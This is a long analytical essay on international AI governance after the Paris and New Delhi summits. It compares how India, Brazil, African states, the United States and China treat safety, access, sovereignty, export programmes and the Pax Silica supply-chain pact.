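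That report came out about a week before the summit. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, wrote afterwards that leaders needed to take the risks much more seriously and that "the summit missed this opportunity". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also called it a missed opportunity. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, had urged countries not to sign the statement. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* describes banners in the main hall promoting "AI Science, not Science Fiction" and a programme with no follow-up from the companies that had promised frameworks. In its other article, RUSI reports that organisations presented the frameworks in hotels around Paris and that the scientific report was discussed in "a back room".

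Bouverot replied that safety remained one of the five tracks and that companies had already made plenty of commitments. Before the summit, she said there was no evidence yet that an AI system could escape human control, and that governments should work from what scientists agreed on. Bengio thinks the possible harm is grave enough to justify precautions before scientists agree. They therefore disagree partly about how much proof a government needs before it acts, which a longer agenda could not resolve.

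Others welcomed the change, including a Tech Policy Press commentary titled *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*. The eTrade for all commentary praised France for turning from speculative dangers to jobs, market concentration and the public good.

The critics have the stronger case on follow-up, because they can judge France against its own plan. The organisers had promised in the press kit to take stock of the companies' safety commitments, but CSIS reports that none of the firms presented its framework at the event and that they used the stage to show new products. RUSI adds that discussion of present harms was also "notably muted", although France had justified the wider agenda by pointing to such harms. That complaint may be overstated, since Axios reported that union leaders warned in the main venue that AI could displace many millions of workers. Bouverot (2025) herself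 listed loss of control among the concerns that AI raises, in an article published three days after the summit.

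## India and the Global South: access to AI as the test of inclusion

Most countries do not build advanced AI. Their governments worry about being left without it because they lack computing power, data, trained people and models that work in their own languages. Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, made this worry the theme of the New Delhi summit. In his opening speech, he said AI "must be democratized", and he wanted it to empower people "especially across the Global South" (PMINDIA, *PM's address at India AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). The Global South is a loose diplomatic term for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific.

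To countries that judge inclusion by access to AI, a safety agenda set by the states that own the technology looks like a way of keeping others out. Rules that restrict who may obtain or release a powerful model most disadvantage countries that do not yet have one. Modi complained that some countries and companies treat AI as a "strategic asset" and develop it in secret. ISAS, a Singapore research institute on South Asia, interprets India's talk of democratisation partly as a hedge against rules made mainly by advanced economies. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), written by participants in the summit, describes a fear in much of the world of being excluded by regulation as well as by cost.

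Modi also argued that developers should share their code, because "millions of young minds" could then make it safer. Governments and researchers had already debated this at Bletchley. *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit* (Lele and Pradhan, 2026) recounts that some thought the most powerful models too dangerous to release without restrictions, while others thought it equally harmful to leave them to a few companies and expected open models to get more scrutiny. Modi did not address the danger of unrestricted release. Extra scrutiny may find flaws in a model, but it does not stop someone from using a copy for an attack. The demand for access is easier to defend, since cheaper computing power and better language coverage do not require anyone to publish the most dangerous systems.

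India's focus on access to AI predates the summit. Its 2018 national AI strategy used the slogan "AIForAll" and gave priority to health care, farming and education. Modi also acknowledged that AI could be dangerous. PMINDIA's *PM's remarks in Leaders' Plenary Session during the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) records that he told the other leaders about the "paper clip problem", a thought experiment in which a machine with a single goal uses up the world's resources to achieve it. He asked companies for "glass box" safety rules that outsiders could see and verify. But in his opening speech he divided people into those who see fear in AI and those who see fortune, and put India firmly in the second group.

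### African and Brazilian positions

African governments can make the strongest case that they are short of computing power. The continent has less than 1% of the world's data centre capacity and sends most of its internet traffic through foreign servers, according to The Secretariat's *Africa's Vision For AI Adoption Is Marred By Structural Challenges*. In the *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence*, reproduced by AI Expo Africa, the signatories promise universities and start-ups affordable high-performance computing and plan regional data centres on a shared high-speed network. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy adds the goal of data sovereignty, meaning control over the data a country's people and institutions produce.

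African officials spoke warmly of India in New Delhi. In ITWeb Africa's *Global South wins hearts at India AI Impact Summit*, one said they wanted to learn how India adapts its systems to local needs and to find partners to help with "limited compute power". But the Africa Declaration calls for an "Africa-first" approach to buying AI, while Modi invited companies to "Design and Develop in India" and "Deliver to the World". If an African government bought Indian systems, it would gain access to AI, but the industry would be in India.

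President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil agreed with India about unequal access, but he blamed the companies that Modi was courting. *How Brazil's AI Governance Vision Got Sidelined at the India Summit* (Dias, 2026) reports that he told the summit "a handful of conglomerates" were taking data from Brazil's citizens, companies and public bodies without returning equivalent value. He said the result is "domination" when a few control the algorithms. 9DASHLINE's *India's AI summit contradictions could undermine its credibility* notes that Brazil, unlike India, wants regulation based on rights.

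Lula also wanted the United Nations to lead. He mentioned other international bodies, including one that China has proposed, but said that none of them "can replace the universality of the United Nations", according to ANBA's *Brazil's Lula calls for UN-led AI governance*. India had accepted a similar position in July 2025, when the BRICS group of emerging economies, to which it belongs, called on the UN to lead the writing of global AI rules. The New Delhi Declaration does not mention the UN. Lula endorsed the declaration, though Dias cites a report that he was reluctant to do so.

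Rafael Zanatta, who directs the campaign group Data Privacy Brasil, told Dias that Modi had spent the past year on an industrial policy "very much aligned with what the US wants". During the summit India joined Pax Silica, an American-led pact on supply chains for the AI industry. Brazil took no part in the discussions, but it acts more like India than its speeches suggest. After his own speech, Lula met Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, and described his plans to attract data centres. Dias also reports that Brazilian public bodies had spent more than $200 million on Google products in three and a half years.

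Brazil led the summit's safety working group with Japan. Data Privacy Brasil's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) explains that Brazil was trying to broaden the meaning of "safety" to include development and sovereignty. India mostly talked about other subjects.

### What the New Delhi Declaration contains

The declaration has a section for each of the summit's seven pillars. Each section states a few general aims and then refers to at least one voluntary initiative. The table is based on the text in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026).

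| Pillar | What the endorsers recognise | Voluntary initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI Resources | Countries need affordable AI resources and internet connections | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI |
| Economic Growth and Social Good | Wide adoption of AI could speed up development | Global AI Impact Commons, for copying successful uses of AI in other regions |
| Secure and Trusted AI | Security matters, as do industry-led voluntary measures | Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice, with a guidance note |
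| Science | Researchers need better access to AI infrastructure | International Network of AI for Science Institutions |
| Access for Social Empowerment | AI can help people get information, services and opportunities | A platform for exchanging knowledge and practices |
| Human Capital | Workers, officials and students need AI skills | Principles for retraining workers and a playbook on workforce development |
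| Resilience, Innovation, and Efficiency | AI puts growing demands on energy and natural resources | Principles for efficient AI and a playbook on resilient infrastructure |

The text is much vaguer about access than the speeches. None of its endorsers promised a specific amount of anything, and it uses the broad term "AI resources" instead of mentioning "data", "languages" or "computing power". The voluntary commitments that India announced for frontier AI companies during the summit were more specific on one point, since they included work on under-represented languages (Perrigo, 2026, *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*).

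The declaration mentions sovereignty once, where the endorsers say they will work towards a shared understanding "while respecting national sovereignty". The phrase protects each government's freedom to make its own choices but does not help it acquire technology. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda of sovereignty* (2026) claims that the signatories committed to adopting frameworks for "interoperable, sovereign AI". The declaration contains no such commitment, though the institute's statement that sovereignty dominated the speeches is better supported.

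Speakers meant different things by sovereignty. Sovereign AI usually refers to infrastructure, data or models that a state controls or can use without depending on a foreign government or firm. Modi emphasised data, which he said "belongs to those who generate it". Brookings, in a report with a European think tank, had argued that most countries cannot build every part of an AI system themselves. It recommended that they identify where they depend on others, reduce the dependence that matters most and use several suppliers. That is sensible for a country with some bargaining power, but a small state may be able to afford only one supplier. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* warns that sovereignty becomes "a marketing opportunity" when governments build vital services on private systems they cannot audit.

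The governments said little about safety. They called "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI the basis of trust and considered it important to deepen their understanding of "potential security aspects", but named no particular danger. The declaration does not contain the words "safety" or "risk". It also does not mention human rights, or the Bletchley and Seoul summits, which the Paris statement had mentioned. Dawn's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reports criticism that the declaration was too generic to protect the public.

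The loose wording probably helped India gather endorsements. The endorsers include Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and China and the United States. A text with specific duties would have lost some of them, so the length of the list is weak evidence that these governments agree on much.

### How the summit served India

Lele and Pradhan, writing for an Indian defence think tank before the summit, praised India's focus on inclusion and advised it to seek results "aligned with India's strategic interests". They saw no conflict between the two. Modi's opening speech also combined inclusion with national interest, moving from welfare for all humanity to an invitation to invest. He called India "a natural hub for affordable, scalable, and secure AI solutions" and said any model that succeeded there could work anywhere.

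Hallam (2026) reports in *India AI summit* that Google and Nvidia promoted plans to expand in India, and that other AI firms announced partnerships with Indian companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested that advanced AI might bring India economic growth of 25% a year, though he admitted the figure might "sound absurd". Because the executives had products to sell, their praise doesn't establish that AI will make India rich, though it does show that the country is an attractive market.

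India also used the summit to present itself as a producer of AI. Modi announced that three Indian companies had launched models or apps during the week. He told the leaders that the government's AI programme had provided 38,000 GPUs (the chips that train and run AI models) and would add 24,000 within six months. Start-ups could use the GPUs at low rates. A national platform offered more than 7,500 datasets and 270 models.

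His better evidence came from India's older digital systems. India runs UPI, an instant payment system, and used a digital platform to organise COVID-19 vaccinations for a very large population. Brookings describes how India plans to build AI services on public systems like these, in 22 languages, without trying to make every chip and model itself. Other developing countries could copy that approach more easily than they could build a frontier model, so India's offer to share its experience has some substance and is a source of soft power.

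Modi called the summit a matter of pride "for the entire Global South", although no other developing country had chosen India to speak for it. Much of the message was for Indians. Perrigo saw government posters across Delhi saying "For India, AI stands for ALL INCLUSIVE", and the public could visit the exhibition. When the summit ended, Ashwini Vaishnaw, the technology minister, announced that Modi's "human-centric AI vision has been accepted by the world", according to Millennium Post's *AI for All*. Vaishnaw overstated what the governments had agreed. Modi had summarised his vision in the acronym MANAV, from a word for "human", which their declaration never mentions.

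The event's organisation did less for India's reputation. Perrigo describes long queues, roads closed for motorcades and delegates who could not reach their own panels. Police or officials reportedly evicted homeless people from the road to the venue. An Indian university had to leave the exhibition after passing off a Chinese-made robot dog as its own invention. One dishonest exhibitor is weak evidence about Indian engineering, but the incident was embarrassing at a summit meant to display domestic technology.

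China was "all but absent" from the summit, in Perrigo's words. The summit fell in the week of the Chinese New Year, which could explain this, but India had chosen the dates and the two countries are strategic rivals. Although China endorsed the declaration, its small presence weakened India's claim to have brought the whole AI world together, because China is the second-largest AI power and was making its own offer to developing countries.

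### Who was included, and in what

The summit was more inclusive than its predecessors in the first sense, membership. Brookings estimates that 300,000 people came to New Delhi, fewer than the Indian government counted but far more than attended any earlier summit. Although the meeting centred on the Global South, only 12 of Africa's 54 countries are on the list of endorsers, compared with all 27 EU members. Countries missing from the list did not necessarily stay away. Ghana is not on it, but Maxwell Ababio of Ghana's Data Protection Commission praised the summit in ITWeb Africa. Still, *India AI Impact Summit*, by the African digital policy group CIPESA, calls the event "a missed opportunity for Africa's voice".

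India did most to make the agenda inclusive. Rwanda helped lead the working group on human capital and Brazil helped lead the one on safety, so developing countries helped prepare the discussions. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) credits India with turning the conversation away from "a handful of elite capitals", but criticises the declaration for not mentioning the UN's work. Digital Watch's *The New Delhi AI Summit between inclusion and fragmentation* agrees that India broadened the discussion, but notes that many of its priorities ended up in working groups and voluntary projects without firm political commitments.

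Job losses from AI also got little attention, though they matter a great deal to Indians. India has a vast technology workforce, and the executives on stage were selling tools that write software. Mishi Choudhary, a technology lawyer, told Perrigo that she was "still waiting for discussions on job eliminations". Modi talked about work, but as an opportunity for people who retrain.

The summit produced the least on access, the third sense of inclusion, though India had made access the purpose of the meeting. The cheap computing power that Modi described was for Indian start-ups, and the infrastructure pledges were also for India. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called at the summit for a $3 billion fund to help developing countries with skills, connections and affordable computing, but the declaration includes no money for such a fund. The declaration itself did not give any country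 processors or datasets, though the voluntary initiatives might widen access later.

India could not have solved this alone, because American and Chinese companies own most of the technology. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Perrigo that other countries have little leverage over how those companies develop AI. His point applies most strongly to small states, but India can offer a huge market and many engineers, which helps explain why the executives came.

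### Invited to speak, without a part in decisions

Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* that civil society groups, such as rights organisations and independent researchers, had more opportunity to take part in New Delhi than at Bletchley. India set up expert groups and approved events before the summit, and included civil society sessions in the main programme. The two organisations behind the article, the Global Network Initiative and a research centre at National Law University Delhi, held their own event there for over 400 people.

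But Hickok and colleagues found that these discussions had little connection to the decisions. Civil society groups could not attend on the day of Modi's speech, when heads of government and company executives were there. The groups were "increasingly invited to speak" but had little part in setting the agenda or agreeing the results. Hickok and colleagues were participants asking for more influence, so their judgement is not neutral. However, the timetable supports it, since EU officials had circulated a nearly final draft beforehand and the sessions in New Delhi had almost no chance to change the text.

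Apar Gupta, whom Dias quotes, argued that the format gave multinational companies "parity with sovereign governments", because executives met leaders behind closed doors while civil society stayed outside. CIPESA reports that more than 40 organisations, researchers and policy specialists, mostly from the Global South, held a separate roundtable on 18 February to discuss their own proposals.

S. Krishnan, the senior official in India's technology ministry, said that opening the summit to the public was a deliberate effort to democratize it and let more people hear leading thinkers in AI. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks such meetings should be small and closed, but not to Hickok and colleagues, who wanted a share in the decisions. Perrigo reports that the organisers restricted entry to the closed day at short notice, apparently for security reasons. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind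 and Anthropic spoke that day to a hall that was more than half empty, so lack of space was not the problem.

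## The United States: keep the lead and export American technology

Most leading AI companies are American, so the United States came to every summit with a lead to protect. Presidents Biden and Trump both wanted to keep that lead but disagreed about how. Biden's officials expected the country that led on safety to write the rules others followed. Trump's officials think such rules mainly slow American companies down, and that the lead will last if other countries run their AI on American chips, cloud services and models.

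### Biden: lead on safety and write the rules

The executive order on AI that Biden signed just before the Bletchley summit required developers to notify the government when they trained very powerful models and to share the results of their safety tests. The threshold for these requirements was 10²⁶ computing operations, which probably no existing model had reached. The order also covered privacy, discrimination and workers' rights, so it went well beyond the two dangers Britain had put first.

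Vice President Kamala Harris then held her own programme in London alongside the British summit. On the summit's first day, she gave a speech at the American embassy and announced the US AI Safety Institute, draft rules for federal agencies' use of AI, and the support of some 30 countries for an American declaration on military AI. She argued that someone who loses their health cover because of a faulty algorithm also faces an existential threat. She also said that the administration intended its domestic measures as a model for other countries, and that America could build a global consensus in a way no other country could.

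The institute was part of the Department of Commerce. Its job was to define the risks of AI systems and advise on how to reduce them, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). It had no power to stop a model's release, but in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models before release. That access gave American officials expertise they could share with other governments to influence how those governments ran their own tests.

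Biden also restricted who could buy American hardware. In January 2025 his administration issued the "diffusion rule", which sorted countries into three groups. Close allies could buy advanced AI chips fairly freely, most other countries faced limits, and China and a few others could buy almost none. India was in the middle group and faced limits, even though it had endorsed the same safety declarations as the United States at Bletchley and Seoul.

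The Carnegie Endowment (2026) dates the end of this rule to May 2025, while ITHome's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*, a Chinese news report on American AI exports, says a new regulation revoked it in November 2026. The administration probably abandoned the rule in 2025 and formally revoked it the following year.

### Vance's case against safety rules

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day in office. Three weeks later Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that he was there to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He set out four aims, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). The first was to keep American AI the world's "gold standard" and the United States the "partner of choice" for other countries. The other three were to avoid excessive regulation, keep AI free of ideological bias and censorship, and ensure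 that workers benefit from it.

Vance argued that restricting AI now would "unfairly benefit incumbents". Using the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, as his example, he said small firms must pay endless legal costs to comply or risk enormous fines, and that some block European users instead. A large company can spread the same costs over far more customers, so a rule meant to restrain powerful firms may protect them from competition.

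This is a serious objection to rules that apply to every developer, but Biden's reporting duty applied only to those training extremely large models. The graduate students and start-ups that Vance promised to protect would never have reached the threshold. His speech defended large companies as well as their smaller competitors. He objected to foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies and complained about the EU's Digital Services Act, whose heaviest duties fall on the largest platforms.

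The other part of his case was about rivals. The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU* quotes him as saying that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". He also warned governments that cheap technology from authoritarian states would leave them dependent on those states. If Chinese developers do not slow down, a rule that delays only American ones may change who leads without making anyone safer. But the argument is weaker against a rule that causes little delay, such as a duty to report test results. It also assumes that rivals would never accept similar limits.

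The United States did not endorse the Paris statement, and Vance's speech is the best evidence of why. The speech was less hostile to international rules than the refusal might suggest, since Vance said the world needed "international regulatory regimes" that help AI grow. He also asked Europeans to be more optimistic. The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) adds that Vance was using the summit and a security conference in Munich that week to display Trump's forceful style of diplomacy.

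### The AI Safety Institute loses "safety"

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained in the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and said that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". This description was strange because the institute had relied on guidance and voluntary agreements.

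CAISI's work changed less than Lutnick implied. It would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models for dangers to national security. The department told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and did not mention discrimination or loss of control. CAISI's new tasks were to assess foreign AI systems, including for hidden backdoors, to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, and to ensure "U.S. dominance of international AI standards".

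Observers disagreed about what this meant. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece for Harvard's Kennedy School, saw a shift from reducing long-term risks towards "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all". MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". The list of tasks partly supports both views, because the government kept the testing that served national security but also told the office to defend American companies against foreign rules. The office may therefore find it awkward to publish a result that would help a foreign regulator.

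### Selling the whole stack

The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, called for exporting complete American AI systems to friendly countries and warned that those countries would otherwise turn to rivals. On the same day, Trump ordered the Department of Commerce to set up an export programme that would offer buyers a "full stack", from chips and data systems to models, security and finished applications.

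The programme took more than a year to produce its first official packages. The Department of Commerce (2026) invited groups of companies to apply between 1 April and 30 June 2026. It received 78 applications, according to its *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). In November it chose 33 groups. By then it had renamed the programme "American SI Exports" (SI stands for "super intelligence").

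Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* reports that only 19 companies lead the 33 groups, because several lead more than one. American trade officials will market the groups' packages to foreign governments and businesses. The companies also get help finding federal finance, and faster decisions on export licences. The business software company Salesforce is among those chosen (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). Many of the chosen companies are well established, which is in tension with Vance's complaint that regulation protects incumbents.

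Being selected for the programme does not give a group an export contract. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) had warned in June that the government might just approve deals the industry would pursue anyway, and argued that it should use the programme as a tool of foreign policy. The selection of 33 groups does not show that it is doing so. Better evidence would be a sale that a Chinese supplier would otherwise have won, or one to a country that could not have paid without American finance.

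### Rejecting global governance in New Delhi

Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the American delegation to New Delhi and told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI". The White House published his speech as *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026). He wanted each country to make its own rules, preferably for particular uses and industries. He supported American laws to protect children, workers and intellectual property, and said the public would trust AI only if policies protected their interests.

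He also used India's argument about access, saying that a focus on "safety and speculative risks" would shut developing countries out of the AI economy. He said they were already falling behind because they lacked money and technical skill, and he offered American help with both. Several federal agencies would provide finance, a new fund at the World Bank would help countries adopt AI, and a branch of the Peace Corps would send technical volunteers. Neither his speech nor the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) gave any amounts.

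Brookings observed that Kratsios had adapted his pitch to the audience's interest in sovereign AI. He defined "real AI sovereignty" as owning and using the best technology for the benefit of one's people. A new National Champions Initiative would include products from the buying country's leading AI companies in American export packages. He contrasted this approach with Biden's diffusion rule, which he said had put India in a "second tier".

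Daily Tribune's *U.S. 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) notes that Kratsios spoke while delegates were still waiting for the summit's joint declaration. The United States then endorsed the declaration, although it had refused to endorse the Paris statement, which was also non-binding.

The wording of the two texts explains much of this. In Paris, governments supported UN talks on AI, promised to work on "information integrity" and put "inclusive" and "sustainable" in the title of their statement. In his speech there, Vance attacked the policing of "so-called misinformation". A year later, Kratsios called climate and equity "ideological, risk-focused obsessions" and complained of an "atmosphere of fear" in the UN's dialogue on AI. The New Delhi Declaration left out the UN and safety and relied on voluntary measures. Other governments could more easily have quoted the Paris text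 against American policy than the New Delhi one.

The match is not perfect, because the declaration also called for wider access to AI and discussed its demand for energy. Those subjects were easier for Washington when the proposed answers were voluntary projects and more efficient systems, both of which American companies could hope to sell.

The choice of host probably mattered too. India was a large market for American technology, and during the summit it joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain pact. A refusal would have embarrassed Modi just as the United States was asking for his cooperation. France, by contrast, belonged to the EU, whose rules Vance had come to criticise. Unlike the differences in wording, which are plain, the host's influence is an inference, because the administration has not explained its decision in these terms.

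### Pax Silica, a group on American terms

The State Department started Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supplies that AI depends on, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The Hudson Institute (2026) lists seven first signatories: the United States, Japan, Israel, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Simanjuntak (2026), of the Asia Society Policy Institute, also counts seven original members. NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* adds the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates, but the Hudson Institute says the Emirates joined later.

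When India signed Pax Silica, Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who designed it, described its members as saying "no to weaponised dependency" (The Tribune, 2026). He meant that a country can threaten to cut off an essential supply it controls. American officials rarely name China in this context, but China dominates the processing of many critical minerals.

The group had 24 members by its second summit, on 25 June 2026. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reports that 35 countries signed a separate declaration on AI that day. Its text, in the Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, is about as vague as the AI safety summit declarations. The signatories "support" policies that encourage innovation and "will also explore" exporting AI technology together, but the text does not mention safety or the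 UN. The Trump administration is therefore willing to promote a vague international statement when it can choose the partners and the subject.

Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* supports the initiative but finds "few tangible outcomes to date". It points to a training programme with Stanford University and to Pax Pass, a system to speed trusted shipments of AI goods through Panama. Bean puts the American funding request for Pax Pass at $50 billion, but Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reports a commitment of $50 million. The smaller figure is far more plausible for a pilot shipping platform.

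Simanjuntak thinks most of South-East Asia sees Pax Silica as a bid for influence against China. Only Singapore and the Philippines had joined from the region by July 2026. Malaysia, Cambodia and Indonesia instead made trade agreements with Washington that included minerals, and so gained some of the same benefits without joining a bloc. The Philippines got plans for a 4,000-acre industrial zone, but protesters in Manila objected that foreign companies would control the country's minerals.

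### Do buyers gain sovereignty or dependence?

A country that builds its hospitals, schools and public services on American AI gives Washington a means of pressure. This danger became much less hypothetical on 12 June 2026, when the Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the company switched both off entirely. Bove (2026) explains in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the order would also have covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

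The government feared that hostile users could bypass the models' safeguards. It lifted the restrictions at the end of June, after Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests. Simanjuntak writes that India asked for reassurance that the restrictions would not return, and that European leaders cited them as a reason to depend less on American models.

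The order was still in force when 35 countries signed the AI declaration in Washington. A State Department representative who was asked about the order there told The National that American "technology dominance" and the protection of critical technologies were "not mutually exclusive". Helberg said the government had been careful about releasing advanced models so that attackers could not use them against America's partners. That is a legitimate security concern, and blocking its own industry's best products shows that the government cared about more than exports. But it does not help a foreign hospital whose software has stopped working. The order also showed that the Trump administration would restrict a model over its dangers, despite what Vance had said about safety.

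Kratsios answered the wider objection at the New Delhi summit by saying that no country could realistically build the whole AI stack alone, and that those who waited until they could would fall behind. He said they should buy the best parts now while their own companies developed. He promised that they could keep sensitive data at home, adapt American open models to local languages and own the infrastructure built for them.

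Helberg takes a harder line in *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*, an essay on the State Department's Substack. He imagines forty governments each paying for a national cloud, a national model and a national champion, and ending up with "synchronized mediocrity". He gives the example of 5G, where the United States had no major maker of the central network equipment, so it bought from allies and focused on the software and services that run on the networks. Simanjuntak says Helberg called digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive", but Helberg used those words for the idea that every country should build its own stack. He thinks countries can be sovereign by inventing something new. Even so, his contempt for national champions is hard to reconcile with the initiative Kratsios announced to support them.

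Both men are right that copying everything would be wasteful, but the 5G comparison leaves out bargaining power. The United States could buy network equipment from Finnish and Swedish companies without much fear because both countries relied on it for far more than it relied on them. Countries such as Kenya and Chile don't have that bargaining power with the United States.

A buyer's dependence also varies with what it buys. A government that downloads an open model can keep running it whatever Washington decides, and it can keep using chips it already owns. But it will eventually need new chips, and Washington may refuse to license them. It has the least control over a closed model such as Fable 5, which runs on the developer's computers, so "It's yours" does not fairly describe such a model, though it does describe a data centre. Most of the best American models are closed.

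Washington strengthened the objection in November 2026. ITHome reports that when the Department of Commerce announced the 33 export groups, it also introduced a rule requiring licences for advanced AI chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The rule also tightened controls on data centres that might supply computing power to companies in restricted countries. The government is responding to a real problem, since chips do reach China through third countries. But the rule covers Singapore even though it was a founding member of Pax Silica. Because the selected exporters get faster licence decisions, buyers in these five countries have a new reason to choose an official American package.

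Some governments expect to manage the risk. The EU joined Pax Silica during the June cut-off, and the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) argued that international cooperation would contribute to the EU's "tech sovereignty". The EU can negotiate as a large market and is paying for its own chip industry. Simanjuntak suggests that smaller countries bargain as a group for specific protections, such as a guarantee of advance notice before Washington cuts off a model. This kind of protection would do more to answer the objection than another promise of partnership, but the declaration the 35 countries signed contains no such guarantee.

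## China: equal membership, development and an organisation based in Shanghai

China has attended all four AI summits, but other governments set the terms. The Chinese government thinks the main fault in AI governance is that a few rich states decide who may have the technology. President Xi Jinping expressed this view in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit, when he announced the Global AI Governance Initiative.

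In that short text, the Chinese government argues that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. Including "social system" rules out treating a one-party state differently from a democracy. The government also objects to exclusive groups of countries and to measures that cut others off from the AI supply chain. It has American chip controls in mind, because a country that cannot buy the processors can make little use of a right to develop AI. It also wants governance to centre on the United Nations, where every state has a seat.

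The Initiative also asks governments to test AI systems, grade them by risk and keep them under human control. China therefore accepted Britain's choice of AI safety as the subject, but denied that a small group of states had the standing to settle it.

China's case is strongest on equality, because a catastrophe caused by a frontier model would harm people in every country, and most of their governments have no say in how companies build these models. Its argument about chips is weaker. An equal right to develop AI does not oblige anyone to sell chips to a rival, particularly when a military can use the same chips. China has itself restricted exports of rare earths, which electronics manufacturers need.

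The Chinese government turned these principles into a programme at the World AI Conference, which Shanghai hosts every July. Its *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, published by Xinhua (2025), calls AI a potential "international public good" that brings unprecedented opportunities and risks. The plan covers infrastructure, open-source software, common standards, safety testing and training for developing countries, and keeps the UN as the main channel. A year later, China made a related argument at a UN meeting on the security of information technology. Its position paper, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026), said that countries should "respect each other’s digital sovereignty" and choose their own paths of development.

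Sovereignty in this sense protects governments. A state that uses AI to censor its citizens could claim it as easily as one that wants to store its health records within its borders.

### Three endorsements in four summits

China attended only the first day of the Bletchley summit. Its vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, repeated China's position on equal rights and said that China was willing to cooperate on safety. Those remarks gave a stated reason for endorsing the declaration, and China gave up little by endorsing it because the text imposed no duties.

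China's absence from the Seoul texts is the hardest to explain. The organisers left China out of the leaders' session, so nobody could expect it to endorse the leaders' declaration. But its delegation attended the ministers' meeting, and the Chinese government does not seem to have explained why China is not among the signatories of the ministers' statement. It may have disliked being asked to define thresholds for severe risk with a group that had excluded its leader. Or it may not have refused to sign at all. Ireland is also missing from the list, and it is very unlikely to have objected to a text that the EU signed.

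China's decision to endorse the Paris statement is easier to explain. Xi sent a vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, and the statement supported UN talks on AI and wider access to it, both of which China had asked for in 2023. Once the United States and Britain had refused to endorse the statement, China could also appear more cooperative than Washington without conceding anything. That may have influenced the decision, but this is an inference, since China already had enough reason to support the text.

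The New Delhi Declaration also suited China because it respected national sovereignty and did not address safety. China had only a thin presence at the summit, plausibly because of the New Year holiday or its rivalry with India, but no official explanation establishes which.

The United States has also endorsed the main texts of three of the four summits. The only ones that China and the United States both endorsed are the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations, which cover different subjects but both require almost nothing. China's record therefore strongly suggests that it wants to be present when governments discuss AI, but gives little indication of what it would agree to do.

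### How WAICO came about

On 26 July 2025, the day the action plan came out, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Ma Zhaoxu, a Chinese foreign ministry official, said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. In November 2025, Xi promoted the idea at a summit of APEC, the forum of 21 Pacific economies. In June 2026, officials said they were speeding up preparations, which CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, described as a response to the Global South's call to close the digital divide.

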